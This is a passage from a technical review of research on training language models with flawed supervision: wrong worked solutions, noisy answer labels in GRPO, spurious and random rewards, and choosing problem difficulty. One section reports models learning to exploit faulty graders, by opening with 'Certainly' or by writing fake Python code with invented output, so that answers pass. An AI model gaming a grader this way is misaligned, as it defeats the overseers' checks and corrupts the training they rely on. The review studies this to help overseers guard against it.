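To get wrong solutions, the researchers sampled three attempts at every problem and subtask from OpenAI models. They used GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. For the whole problems, the paper names GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in others. The researchers kept a problem or subtask only if at least one attempt reached a wrong answer. For the correct solution, they used another attempt or, if all three had failed, the original solution rewritten in the same style. This left 42,274 whole problems and 67,328 subtasks,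 each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Every whole problem had at least one of its subtasks in the subtask set.

The researchers then made versions of both sets with outcome error rates (the share of solutions whose final answer is wrong) from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. For a rate of 20%, they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with the incorrect ones to the same problems.

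The student, Llama-3-8B, first trained on 164,162 problems from elementary school, middle school and the three easiest levels of MATH. Copies of the resulting model then went through two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the different versions of the two sets. The test problems were 500 from MATH, 220 from the American SAT, 118 from the Chinese college entrance exam (the Gaokao), 163 from an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEE) and 213 from olympiads.

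### Nine wrong answers in ten

Training on whole solutions gave higher accuracy than training on subtasks on all five tests. The student trained on whole solutions with 90% wrong answers solved 44.8% of the MATH problems, about 11 points more than the student trained on subtasks with only 10% wrong answers. On the Gaokao problems, the difference was 16.9 points. On several tests, whole solutions with 90% wrong answers also gave higher accuracy than subtask solutions with no wrong answers.

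The outcome error rate made little difference. Accuracy on MATH varied by 4.6 points across all eleven versions of the whole-problem set and by 9.4 points for the subtasks. On the JEE problems, accuracy was higher with whole solutions that were all wrong than with a set in which 10% were wrong, though this could easily be chance on a test of 163 questions.

The actual error rates were slightly lower than stated. When the researchers examined 60 of the supposedly wrong whole solutions, six did not qualify, mostly because they were correct. The 90% set was therefore probably a little over 80% wrong, which is still far above the 50% at which randomly flipped yes/no labels become worthless.

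### One slip and a wrong answer

A worked solution contains much more than its answer. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 20 terms of the sequence 3, 7, 11, and so on, and the overseer writes:

1. The 20th term is the first term plus 19 times the difference of 4.
2. 19 × 4 = 74.
3. The 20th term is 3 + 74 = 77.
4. The average term is (3 + 77)/2 = 40.
5. The sum is 20 × 40 = 800.

The right answer is 820, because 19 × 4 is 76. The outcome is wrong, but only the second step contains an error. The later steps use the wrong number correctly, so He and colleagues do not count them as errors. The step-wise error rate, the average share of steps in a solution that are wrong or irrelevant, is 20% here. If the overseer had just multiplied 20 × 3 × 4 and written 240, the outcome would be equally wrong, but the step-wise error rate would be 100%. Since the student learns to imitate every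 line, the five-line solution still mostly teaches it a sound method.

The wrong whole solutions were mostly of this kind. In a manual review of 60, the average solution had 1.36 wrong steps out of 13.08, and the average share of wrong steps was 11.7%. At that rate, a training set with 90% wrong answers would have about 10% wrong steps. Going from no wrong answers to all wrong answers would raise the share of wrong steps from roughly zero to 12%, which would explain why accuracy barely changed.

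A right answer doesn't guarantee sound steps either. The paper's original solution to the problem about m includes the false step that m must be at least −1.5, but its final answer is correct and includes every number below −1. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions in which Google's Gemma-2-27B got the right answer and judged four fundamentally flawed. Of ten solutions in which the model got the wrong answer, six had only minor problems.

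Step-wise error may also help explain why whole problems beat subtasks, as He and colleagues suggest, but it cannot be the main reason. Wrong subtask solutions averaged 1.14 wrong steps out of 5.96, or about 19%, because a single slip is a larger share of a short solution. But a subtask set with 10% wrong answers still has only about 2% wrong steps, compared with 10% for the whole-problem set that beat it. The whole solutions must have had some advantage that outweighed their extra errors.

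### Teachers that make worse mistakes

To see whether the severity of errors mattered, He and colleagues had four other models write whole solutions to the same problems. Most of their answers were also wrong, but they made more mistakes along the way. The last two columns give the student's accuracy, in per cent:

| Source of the whole solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong steps in wrong solutions | MATH | Average of five tests |
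|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11.7% | 45 | 34 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 30.2% | 34 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% | 29 | 21 |
| Command-R, August 2024 | 87.7% | 40.0% | 33 | 21 |
| Command-R, March 2024 | 91.3% | 62.6% | 15 | 14 |

The best and worst teachers had almost the same share of wrong answers, but their students scored 30 points apart on MATH. Whole solutions by the March version of Cohere's Command-R were worse training data than the subtask solutions on four of the five tests, so whole problems lose their advantage when the solutions are bad enough. Students trained on subtasks with 10% wrong answers scored about 34% on MATH and 24% on the Gaokao problems, close to the scores of those trained on Llama-3-70B's whole solutions. So the break-even point on those two tests was somewhere around 30% wrong steps.

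That figure is only a rough guide because it is based on five teachers and 60 reviewed solutions from each. The teachers probably differed in style and choice of method as well as in error rate. A better-controlled experiment would add more errors to the same teacher's solutions, but He and colleagues leave that for later work.

Chandra and colleagues tested something close to this. They had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions by the same model that reached the right answer. The student, Gemma-2-2B, scored 23% when none of the solutions were deliberately flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. It scored 12% with no training, so training only on the flawed solutions made it worse. When it was trained on ordinary Gemma-2-27B solutions that reached the wrong answer,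 it scored 19%. The scores after training are the best each student reached at any point, so they are somewhat inflated, but they fell steadily as the share of deliberately flawed solutions rose.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) finds a similar contrast by altering good solutions. Changing digits or final answers hurt a 32-billion-parameter student model only a little, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps hurt it a lot. This suggests that the student is learning how one step leads to the next, and a subtask also cuts that sequence of steps short.

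The step-wise error rate is an imperfect measure of quality because it gives every step equal weight. Suppose one of the mathematicians writes a 13-step proof and replaces the hardest step with a false claim that it follows from standard arguments. The proof's error rate is 8%, lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but it lacks the step that was most important for training the model.

### Training on the whole problem and its parts

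An overseer who has both kinds of solution can use both. He and colleagues combined whole-problem sets with subtask sets at seven pairs of error rates. For one pair, 20% wrong whole solutions with 10% wrong subtasks, the printed scores are identical on every test to those for 80% wrong whole solutions alone. The latter match a separate chart, so the mixture's scores are probably a copying error. These are the average accuracies over the five tests for the other six mixtures, in per cent:

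| Wrong answers in whole solutions | Whole solutions only | With fully correct subtasks | With partly wrong subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.9 | 35.2 | – |
| 50% | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 (10% wrong) |
| 80% | 33.6 | 35.6 | 36.0 (10% wrong), 34.5 (40% wrong) |

Adding subtasks improved the average every time, but only by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The paper also gives a second set of scores for the mixture with the largest gain, which would reduce that gain to 1.0 point. Differences this small could be luck, because the tests are short enough that the choice of questions alone would typically shift each average by about 1.4 points. Whole solutions that were 50% wrong also scored 2.5 points higher than those that were 20% wrong, and there is no good reason to think the extra errors helped.

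He and colleagues checked whether the gain came only from seeing the same material twice. Starting from the 50% wrong whole solutions, they either doubled the number of passes through the data, which gave an average of 33.0%, or added rephrased copies of the problems, which gave 34.6%. The mixture with 10% wrong subtasks gave 36.0%. But both alternatives are weak comparisons, because the unmodified whole solutions gave 35.4%.

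Adding subtasks helped more when the solutions to whole problems were very bad. With the March Command-R solutions, it raised the average from about 14% to 18%. But the mixture scored 24.6% on MATH and 5.1% on the Gaokao problems, while the subtasks alone scored 34% and 24%. An overseer with good solutions to the parts and very poor solutions to the whole should leave the poor ones out.

### How far the result reaches

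The student had trained on 164,162 easier problems before the comparison began. The experiment therefore tests what to add after extensive, reliable training on easy problems, when the student may have had little left to learn from short, simple solutions. A student without that training might have gained more from the subtasks.

Length could also account for much of the result. At 13 steps per whole solution and 6 per subtask, the whole-problem set contained about 550,000 steps and the subtask set about 400,000. After filtering, each whole problem had an average of 1.6 subtasks, totalling fewer than ten steps, so some of the original reasoning was missing. A student that has practised six-step solutions may also stop too early on a problem that needs thirteen. He and colleagues checked that the questions in the two sets were worded similarly, but that check did not cover the solutions. A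 fairer test would include every part and an exercise in combining them.

The wrong solutions also came from models considerably stronger than the student. An overseer of a very capable model would be in the opposite position. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested that case with teachers weaker than their students. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and small models that had been through reinforcement learning wrote solutions to the three hardest levels of MATH. Accuracy on the MATH test, in per cent, was:

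| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Student before training | Trained on all solutions | Trained on right-answer solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

The larger teacher's unfiltered solutions helped the student, although that teacher was slightly less accurate than the student. The smaller teacher's unfiltered solutions made the student worse. For both teachers, keeping only the solutions with correct answers improved the results a good deal, so the outcome error rate is more harmful than the results with GPT-4o-mini suggest. Yuan and colleagues could filter the solutions because they knew the answers, but an overseer of hard tasks often doesn't know them.

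Other experiments with capable teachers support He and colleagues' finding that wrong answers do little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, of which 22,222 had right answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong ones reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on the right ones, and made 94.7% of the improvement. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. One student's accuracy on these rose from about 13% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for its counterpart trained on right answers, so it can't have been memorising the wrong answers to any great extent.

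Discarding wrong solutions can also remove useful training data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. The filter had mostly removed long solutions to difficult problems. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and the difference in scores amounts to only two of the AIME's 30 questions.

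These experiments support He and colleagues' claim that slips are harmless, but they tested flawed solutions to whole problems and didn't compare them with correct solutions to parts.

Training on flawed solutions works less well for some tasks. Chandra and colleagues also used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers, but only 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones. In reading comprehension, *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B did best when trained only on reasoning that led to right answers, and that adding reasoning that led to wrong answers made it worse.

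Training on flawed solutions may work even less well for research proofs. He and colleagues scored only final answers, so their tests would not show whether the student had learned bad reasoning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) examined both final answers and intermediate steps in question answering. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers gave final answers that were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those of models trained on correct steps, but their own intermediate steps were worse. This may not matter to someone who only wants an answer, but a proof needs correct steps.

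### Why Hase and colleagues reached the opposite advice

He et al. recommend prioritizing hard tasks, whereas Hase et al. found that easy data is often better value for money. Both can be right because the two studies used different labels, easy tasks and amounts of training.

Most of the labels in the Hase experiments were single answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, so a wrong label contained no correct steps to learn from. When Hase and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the hard questions, 20% of what a model could learn from the labels was wrong. He and colleagues gave 90% of the hard problems a wrong answer, but only about 10% of the steps were wrong. Their data was therefore more accurate by the measure that seems to matter for training.

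The easy tasks in the earlier experiments were complete questions, so the model practised everything from reading the question to committing to an answer. The subtasks were fragments of longer arguments. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that completeness matters more than difficulty. They fine-tuned two base models on complete worked solutions, using only problems that each model could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved almost as much as when they trained on 3,000 random problems. Easy problems can therefore work well in supervised fine-tuning if the solutions are complete, although problems that are easy for a model are not always easy for people to label.

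The amount of training differed more than a hundredfold. Hase and colleagues used at most 320 examples, which is enough to elicit knowledge but not to teach much. Tens of thousands of long solutions can also teach a student how to organise an argument it couldn't previously complete. With that much data, occasional random errors largely average out, and the transfer gap determines the outcome, as it did for large budgets in the worked example.

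He and colleagues also held the set of problems fixed rather than the cost, so they did not ask how many subtask solutions an overseer could buy for the price of one whole solution. That question was central to the case for easy data.

For the mathematicians, the closer match depends on whether they grade proofs or write them. If they grade proofs, each label is a single verdict, so a wrong label contains no correct steps that could still be useful. If they write proofs, a complete argument with a few errors may well be more useful than a handful of perfect lemmas. But in 100 hours they could write perhaps a few dozen research proofs at best, which is much closer to the amounts in the Hase experiments than to 42,274 solutions.

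## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

The mathematicians could also let the model write the solutions. In RLVR, they supply only a final answer for each problem, and a program rewards the attempts that reach it. Unlike a flawed solution, a wrong final answer contains no correct steps for the model to learn from, and its effect depends largely on whether the model ever gives that answer itself.

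### One problem with a wrong stored answer

Most research on RLVR uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. In the earlier problem about the sum of the first 20 terms of 3, 7, 11 and so on, the right answer is 820, but suppose the overseer mistakenly stored 800.

GRPO first has the model attempt the problem several times, say eight. Five attempts end in 820, two in 800 and one in 780. The program gives a reward of 1 to the two attempts that match the stored answer and 0 to the other six. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

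$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two attempts ending in 800 each have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. The model becomes more likely to repeat the slip that leads to 800 and less likely to reason its way to 820.

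If the overseer had stored 8,200 instead, no attempt would match, so all eight rewards and their mean would be zero. Every advantage would also be zero (in practice, GRPO adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the model would learn nothing from the problem. This would waste the label and the eight attempts, but it wouldn't mislead the model.

### Wrong answers the model gives and wrong answers it doesn't

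Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears at least once in about 8% of groups of eight sampled answers, while one that it gives 20% of the time appears in about 83%.

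To compare the two kinds, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and made between 10% and 90% of the labels wrong. For inactive labels, they stored strings that the model was very unlikely to write. Active labels were harder to arrange, because a wrong answer chosen in advance might not turn up when the model attempted the problem. They therefore waited for the model's attempts during training and used one of its wrong answers as the label. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent, averaged over six mathematics tests and over three tests of science and general knowledge:

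| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8% in mathematics and 27.7% in the other subjects. With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems had a usable label, but the model still gained 11 points in mathematics. With 90% active labels, it scored lower than before training. Between 30% and 70%, scores under the two kinds of label differed by less than two points in mathematics but by five to eight in the other subjects.

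Inactive labels may do harm as well as waste problems. When Yang and colleagues used 4,000 problems with half the labels inactive, the model scored 40.5% in mathematics. It scored 44.5% with 800 problems and 10% inactive labels, although the larger set had nearly three times as many correct labels. Either the useless problems interfered somehow, or scores vary by several points between runs.

The model withstood 70% active labels partly because learning carries over between problems. Early in training, its most common answer became more accurate on mislabelled problems as well as on correctly labelled ones. Yang and colleagues prove that this can continue as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

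$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the push from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much training on one problem helps with another. The proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong stored one, which is doubtful for hard problems.

They also used the effect to repair labels. When the model's most common answer to a problem kept getting more common and matched the answer that had dominated so far, they replaced the stored label with that answer. With half the labels active and wrong, this raised the mathematics average from 35.5% to 41.9%. A method that ignored the stored labels and always rewarded the most common answer reached only 36.9%, so the stored labels were useful even when half were wrong. With 90% active labels, the repaired run reached 25.1%, about the model's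 starting score.

### Large gains from wrong and random rewards

If active wrong labels reinforce mistakes, training on nothing else should make a model worse. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, using five different rewards. It began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and gained the following:

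| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

The wrong answers came from the model itself. Shao and colleagues had it answer each problem repeatedly and kept the problems where its most common answer was wrong.

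They suggest two reasons why such labels could help. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewarded attempts contained a good deal of correct reasoning. Wrong labels also rewarded correct formatting, because an attempt could earn a reward only if it ended in an answer the program could read.

Neither reason applies to coin flips. Before training, 65% of the model's solutions included Python code. The model could not run the code, so it made up the output. These solutions were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for solutions in prose alone. All the flawed rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or higher. Shao and colleagues got much of the gain without training by making every solution begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of two Llama models by more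 than 20 points.

Rewards assigned by coin flip don't depend on the kind of solution, so something else must have tilted training towards code. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has moved by about 20% from its value when the model wrote the attempt. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Clipping therefore tends to reinforce what the model already does. When they turned it off, accuracy rose or fell by chance instead of improving steadily.

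Other researchers dispute this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic grading and consider the question open. One of the studies, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), concludes that the clipping effect is too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Another, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), attributes Qwen's gains to contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

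The effect was narrow even in Shao and colleagues' own results. Llama and OLMo models gained little from wrong or random rewards, and often got worse. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems are newer than the models, the flawed rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct labels worked clearly better. In a revised summary from February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

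These gains don't justify careless grading by overseers. They are an extreme case of elicitation, in which the reward carried no information about which answers were right and the model only switched to a habit that worked well for it.

### Taking the right answers out of the wrong ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the labels with these lists. They discarded 16.4% of the labels as correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

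They retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this set. With wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, an easier competition, than it did with correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

This correction affects the size of the gap less than it might seem. On MATH-500, the model trained on wrong labels already scored 5 points below the one trained on correct labels in the original experiment, and 9 points below after the clean-up. The comparison with the box reward is stronger evidence against the idea that wrong labels can teach mathematics, because it suggests that the model's gains had little to do with the labels' content.

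Training records show that the wrong labels reinforced the model's existing errors. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. It also stopped exploring sooner and wrote shorter solutions. On AIME problems, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000. These left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. They differ from Shao and colleagues' coin flips, which rewarded right and wrong attempts equally often. A random number is nearly always inactive and only wastes the problem, but occasionally a bad attempt matches it by luck. If one attempt in a group of 16 does so, its advantage is 3.87, and the other 15 attempts, including all the correct ones, get −0.26. Almost every update therefore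 rewards a lucky guess at the expense of sound reasoning, which probably explains the drop in accuracy.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points on average at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO, some of them designed to cope with errors. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO with the same partly wrong labels. One version corrects the rewards for a known error rate, much as the corrected loss for yes/no labels does, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. It assumes that errors occur at random, but here they depended on the problem.

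Their experiment most relevant to an overseer used mistakes people had made. Each example in BIRD, a public dataset, pairs a question about a database with a query a person wrote to answer it. During training, the model earns a reward if its query returns the same result as the person's. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples by hand, with one of them proposing corrections and another checking them, and found errors in 372, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions. On a separately corrected test, the models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

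It isn't clear how much of this loss came from misleading labels and how much from having fewer good ones. Training on only the 228 examples whose labels were originally correct would have separated the two effects, but Zhu and Kang don't report that comparison. An overseer could also have used it to decide whether to repair bad labels or throw them away.

### Why some models tolerate more error

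Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and artificial puzzles about graphs and grids, which are rare in pretraining text. They replaced up to 90% of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. In most cases, up to 30% wrong labels made little difference. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on the puzzles, did noticeably worse with 50% or more wrong.

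Models whose training reward soon stopped rising, or saturated, on correct labels generally coped worse with wrong ones. With eight correctly labelled mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates to come within 1% of its highest reward, and by then it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 updates and gained 10.8 points. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so it was apparently memorising wrong answers as readily as right ones. An overseer can detect saturation from the rewards alone, without knowing any right answers.

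The other sign was reasoning faithfulness, or whether a solution's steps support its final answer. Rahman and colleagues had an AI judge assess this, with a small human check. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning much less often than Qwen's did. If a model can reach an answer that its reasoning doesn't support, it can also learn a wrong answer without changing how it reasons.

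With only two model families, faithfulness might be one of many differences between them. Rahman and colleagues therefore tried to make Llama3.2-3B more robust before reinforcement learning. They trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned each copy on either full reasoning or final solutions alone. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the model more faithful. They conclude that it is necessary for learning from weak supervision and that extra pretraining amplifies its effect. That fits their tests with very few problems and with rewards for the most common answer. But when 70% of the labels were wrong, neither kind of fine-tuning helped much without the extra pretraining. With the extra pretraining, even fine-tuning on final solutions alone brought modest gains. A model seems to need some knowledge of a subject to resist wrong labels about it.

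These findings are closer to Zhu and Kang's than the two titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels could easily count as "little difference", and a Qwen model that keeps improving with 70% wrong labels may still be well behind one trained with correct labels. Both papers find that heavy corruption does harm, and in both, most of the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes.

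The two studies used different kinds of problems, however. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, so the reward reinforced an answer the model already preferred. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and used its most common wrong answer as the label. On many of these problems, the right answer was probably even more common. A model that answers correctly ten times in 16 and gives the labeled wrong answer three times already prefers the right answer, and the wrong reward has to overcome that preference. Rahman and colleagues also didn't test unrelated random labels or errors made by people, which produced some of Zhu and Kang's largest losses.

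### Random misgrading and mistakes a model can exploit

An overseer who grades attempts directly can also be wrong at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts, choosing afresh each time. Reversing the rewards reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is therefore

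$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

This is the factor by which random errors weaken yes/no labels, and the update still points in the right direction on average as long as p is below 50%. The final score stayed within one point of error-free training at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The margins of error are wider than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could be between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8. Misgrading single attempts seemed to do more harm than reversing whole groups. It lowered the score by about four points at an error rate of 10%, though this figure comes from only two runs.

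*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random grading errors with patterned ones on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly just slowed training. A grader that rejected correct answers written in a particular format had the same effect, because the model stopped using that format and kept learning.

Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. One grader passed any attempt that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with it and still did the arithmetic properly, but soon nearly every attempt passed, so the advantages shrank towards zero and the model stopped improving. Another grader passed anything containing "python", and the model learned to write imitation code and invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an error-free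 grader. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing Python had been associated with better answers, so whether the habit helps or harms can depend on the model.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A grader that is almost always right can still cause a collapse, because a rare false pass becomes common once the model learns what triggers it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

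Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their whole review that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Their evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Why hard tasks are more exposed

In GRPO, wrong labels on hard problems can produce updates more often than right ones. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a hard problem in 1% of its attempts and a tempting wrong answer in 20%. If the label is right, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a match, and the model learns nothing from the other 92%. If the label is the tempting wrong answer, 83% of groups contain a match. When 10% of the overseer's labels are tempting wrong answers and the rest are right, about 7% of all groups push the model towards the right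 answer and 8% push it away, so the wrong labels cause most of the updates. On an easier problem that the model solves half the time, nearly every group with a right label would contain a match, and the same error rate would do far less damage.

Whether the overseer's mistakes are tempting in this sense depends on where they come from. The model will seldom happen to make the same misprint or the same slip in a long calculation. It will probably take the same plausible but invalid shortcuts, however, because it learned mathematics from texts by people who take them.

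Research proofs usually have no short answer to store, so the mathematicians would have to grade the model's attempts themselves. Every proof they wrongly pass is one the model can write, so all of these mistakes can affect training. Random lapses in attention will mostly slow the model's learning, but the model can exploit graders who habitually pass proofs that skip the hardest step. Eight to twenty research grades would cover only one or two groups of attempts, so a reward model would have to grade the rest, and it would wrongly pass the same kinds of proofs.

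When rewards come from stored answers, the overseer can guard against errors with less work. A wrong stored answer misleads the model only when an attempt matches it, so the overseer can let the model try the problems first and then recheck only the answers that some attempt matched. On hard problems, these may be a small fraction of the stored answers.

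## Which difficulty to train on and in what order

Wrong labels can outweigh right ones on hard problems, but difficulty matters even when every label is right. In reinforcement learning, a correct label has no effect if the model always or never solves the problem.

### When a correct grade is useless

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is p, so a success is 1 − p above average and a failure is p below it. The variance of the reward, which is its average squared distance from the average, is

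$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

*Prompt replay* (2026) shows that when training compares each reward with the average, the improvement from a small update is at most proportional to this variance. It is zero when p is 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that all G attempts in a group earn the same reward, and so teach nothing, as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight:

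| Success rate | Variance | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 85% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which reduces the advantage of a problem solved 50% of the time over one solved 2% of the time from about 13 times to about 3.6 times. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps of training on a task far beyond the model's ability.

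The 2% and 98% problems have the same variance, but if training works, the 2% problem becomes more informative as it moves towards 50%, while the 98% problem becomes less informative as it moves towards 100%.

Random grading errors don't change which problems are best for training. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a grader that errs equally often on right and wrong attempts slows learning, but the model still learns fastest from problems it solves half the time.

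Grades make poor rewards when the model almost always passes or almost always fails, however hard the problems are for the overseer. If the model already proves 98% of textbook exercises, the mathematicians' 400 grades will include only about eight fails. If it proves 2% of research problems, there is a 67% chance that all 20 of the research proofs they grade deserve to fail. The mathematicians would do better with problems that they can grade quickly and that the model solves about half the time. Such problems should exist, since Kordi and colleagues found little agreement between which problems are hard for people and which are hard for models.

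This argument applies only to pass/fail rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, a model can learn from a correct solution it would never have found itself. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared equal amounts of equally clean translation data. Accuracy on technical terms was 78.7% after training with no hard examples and 89.9% after training with only hard ones.

### Which problems to label on a fixed budget

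Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which problems an overseer should choose when the budget covers only a tenth of them. They used 7,473 problems from GSM8K and 125 puzzles about tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. Before training, each model tried every GSM8K problem five times and every puzzle ten times. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on the tenth it had solved least often, the tenth it had solved most often, a tenth from the middle or a random tenth. The answers came with the datasets, so label errors probably played little part. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

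| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Puzzles, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest problems always gave the best results, though sometimes only slightly better than training on a random selection. The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in the paper's tables is about 40 points.

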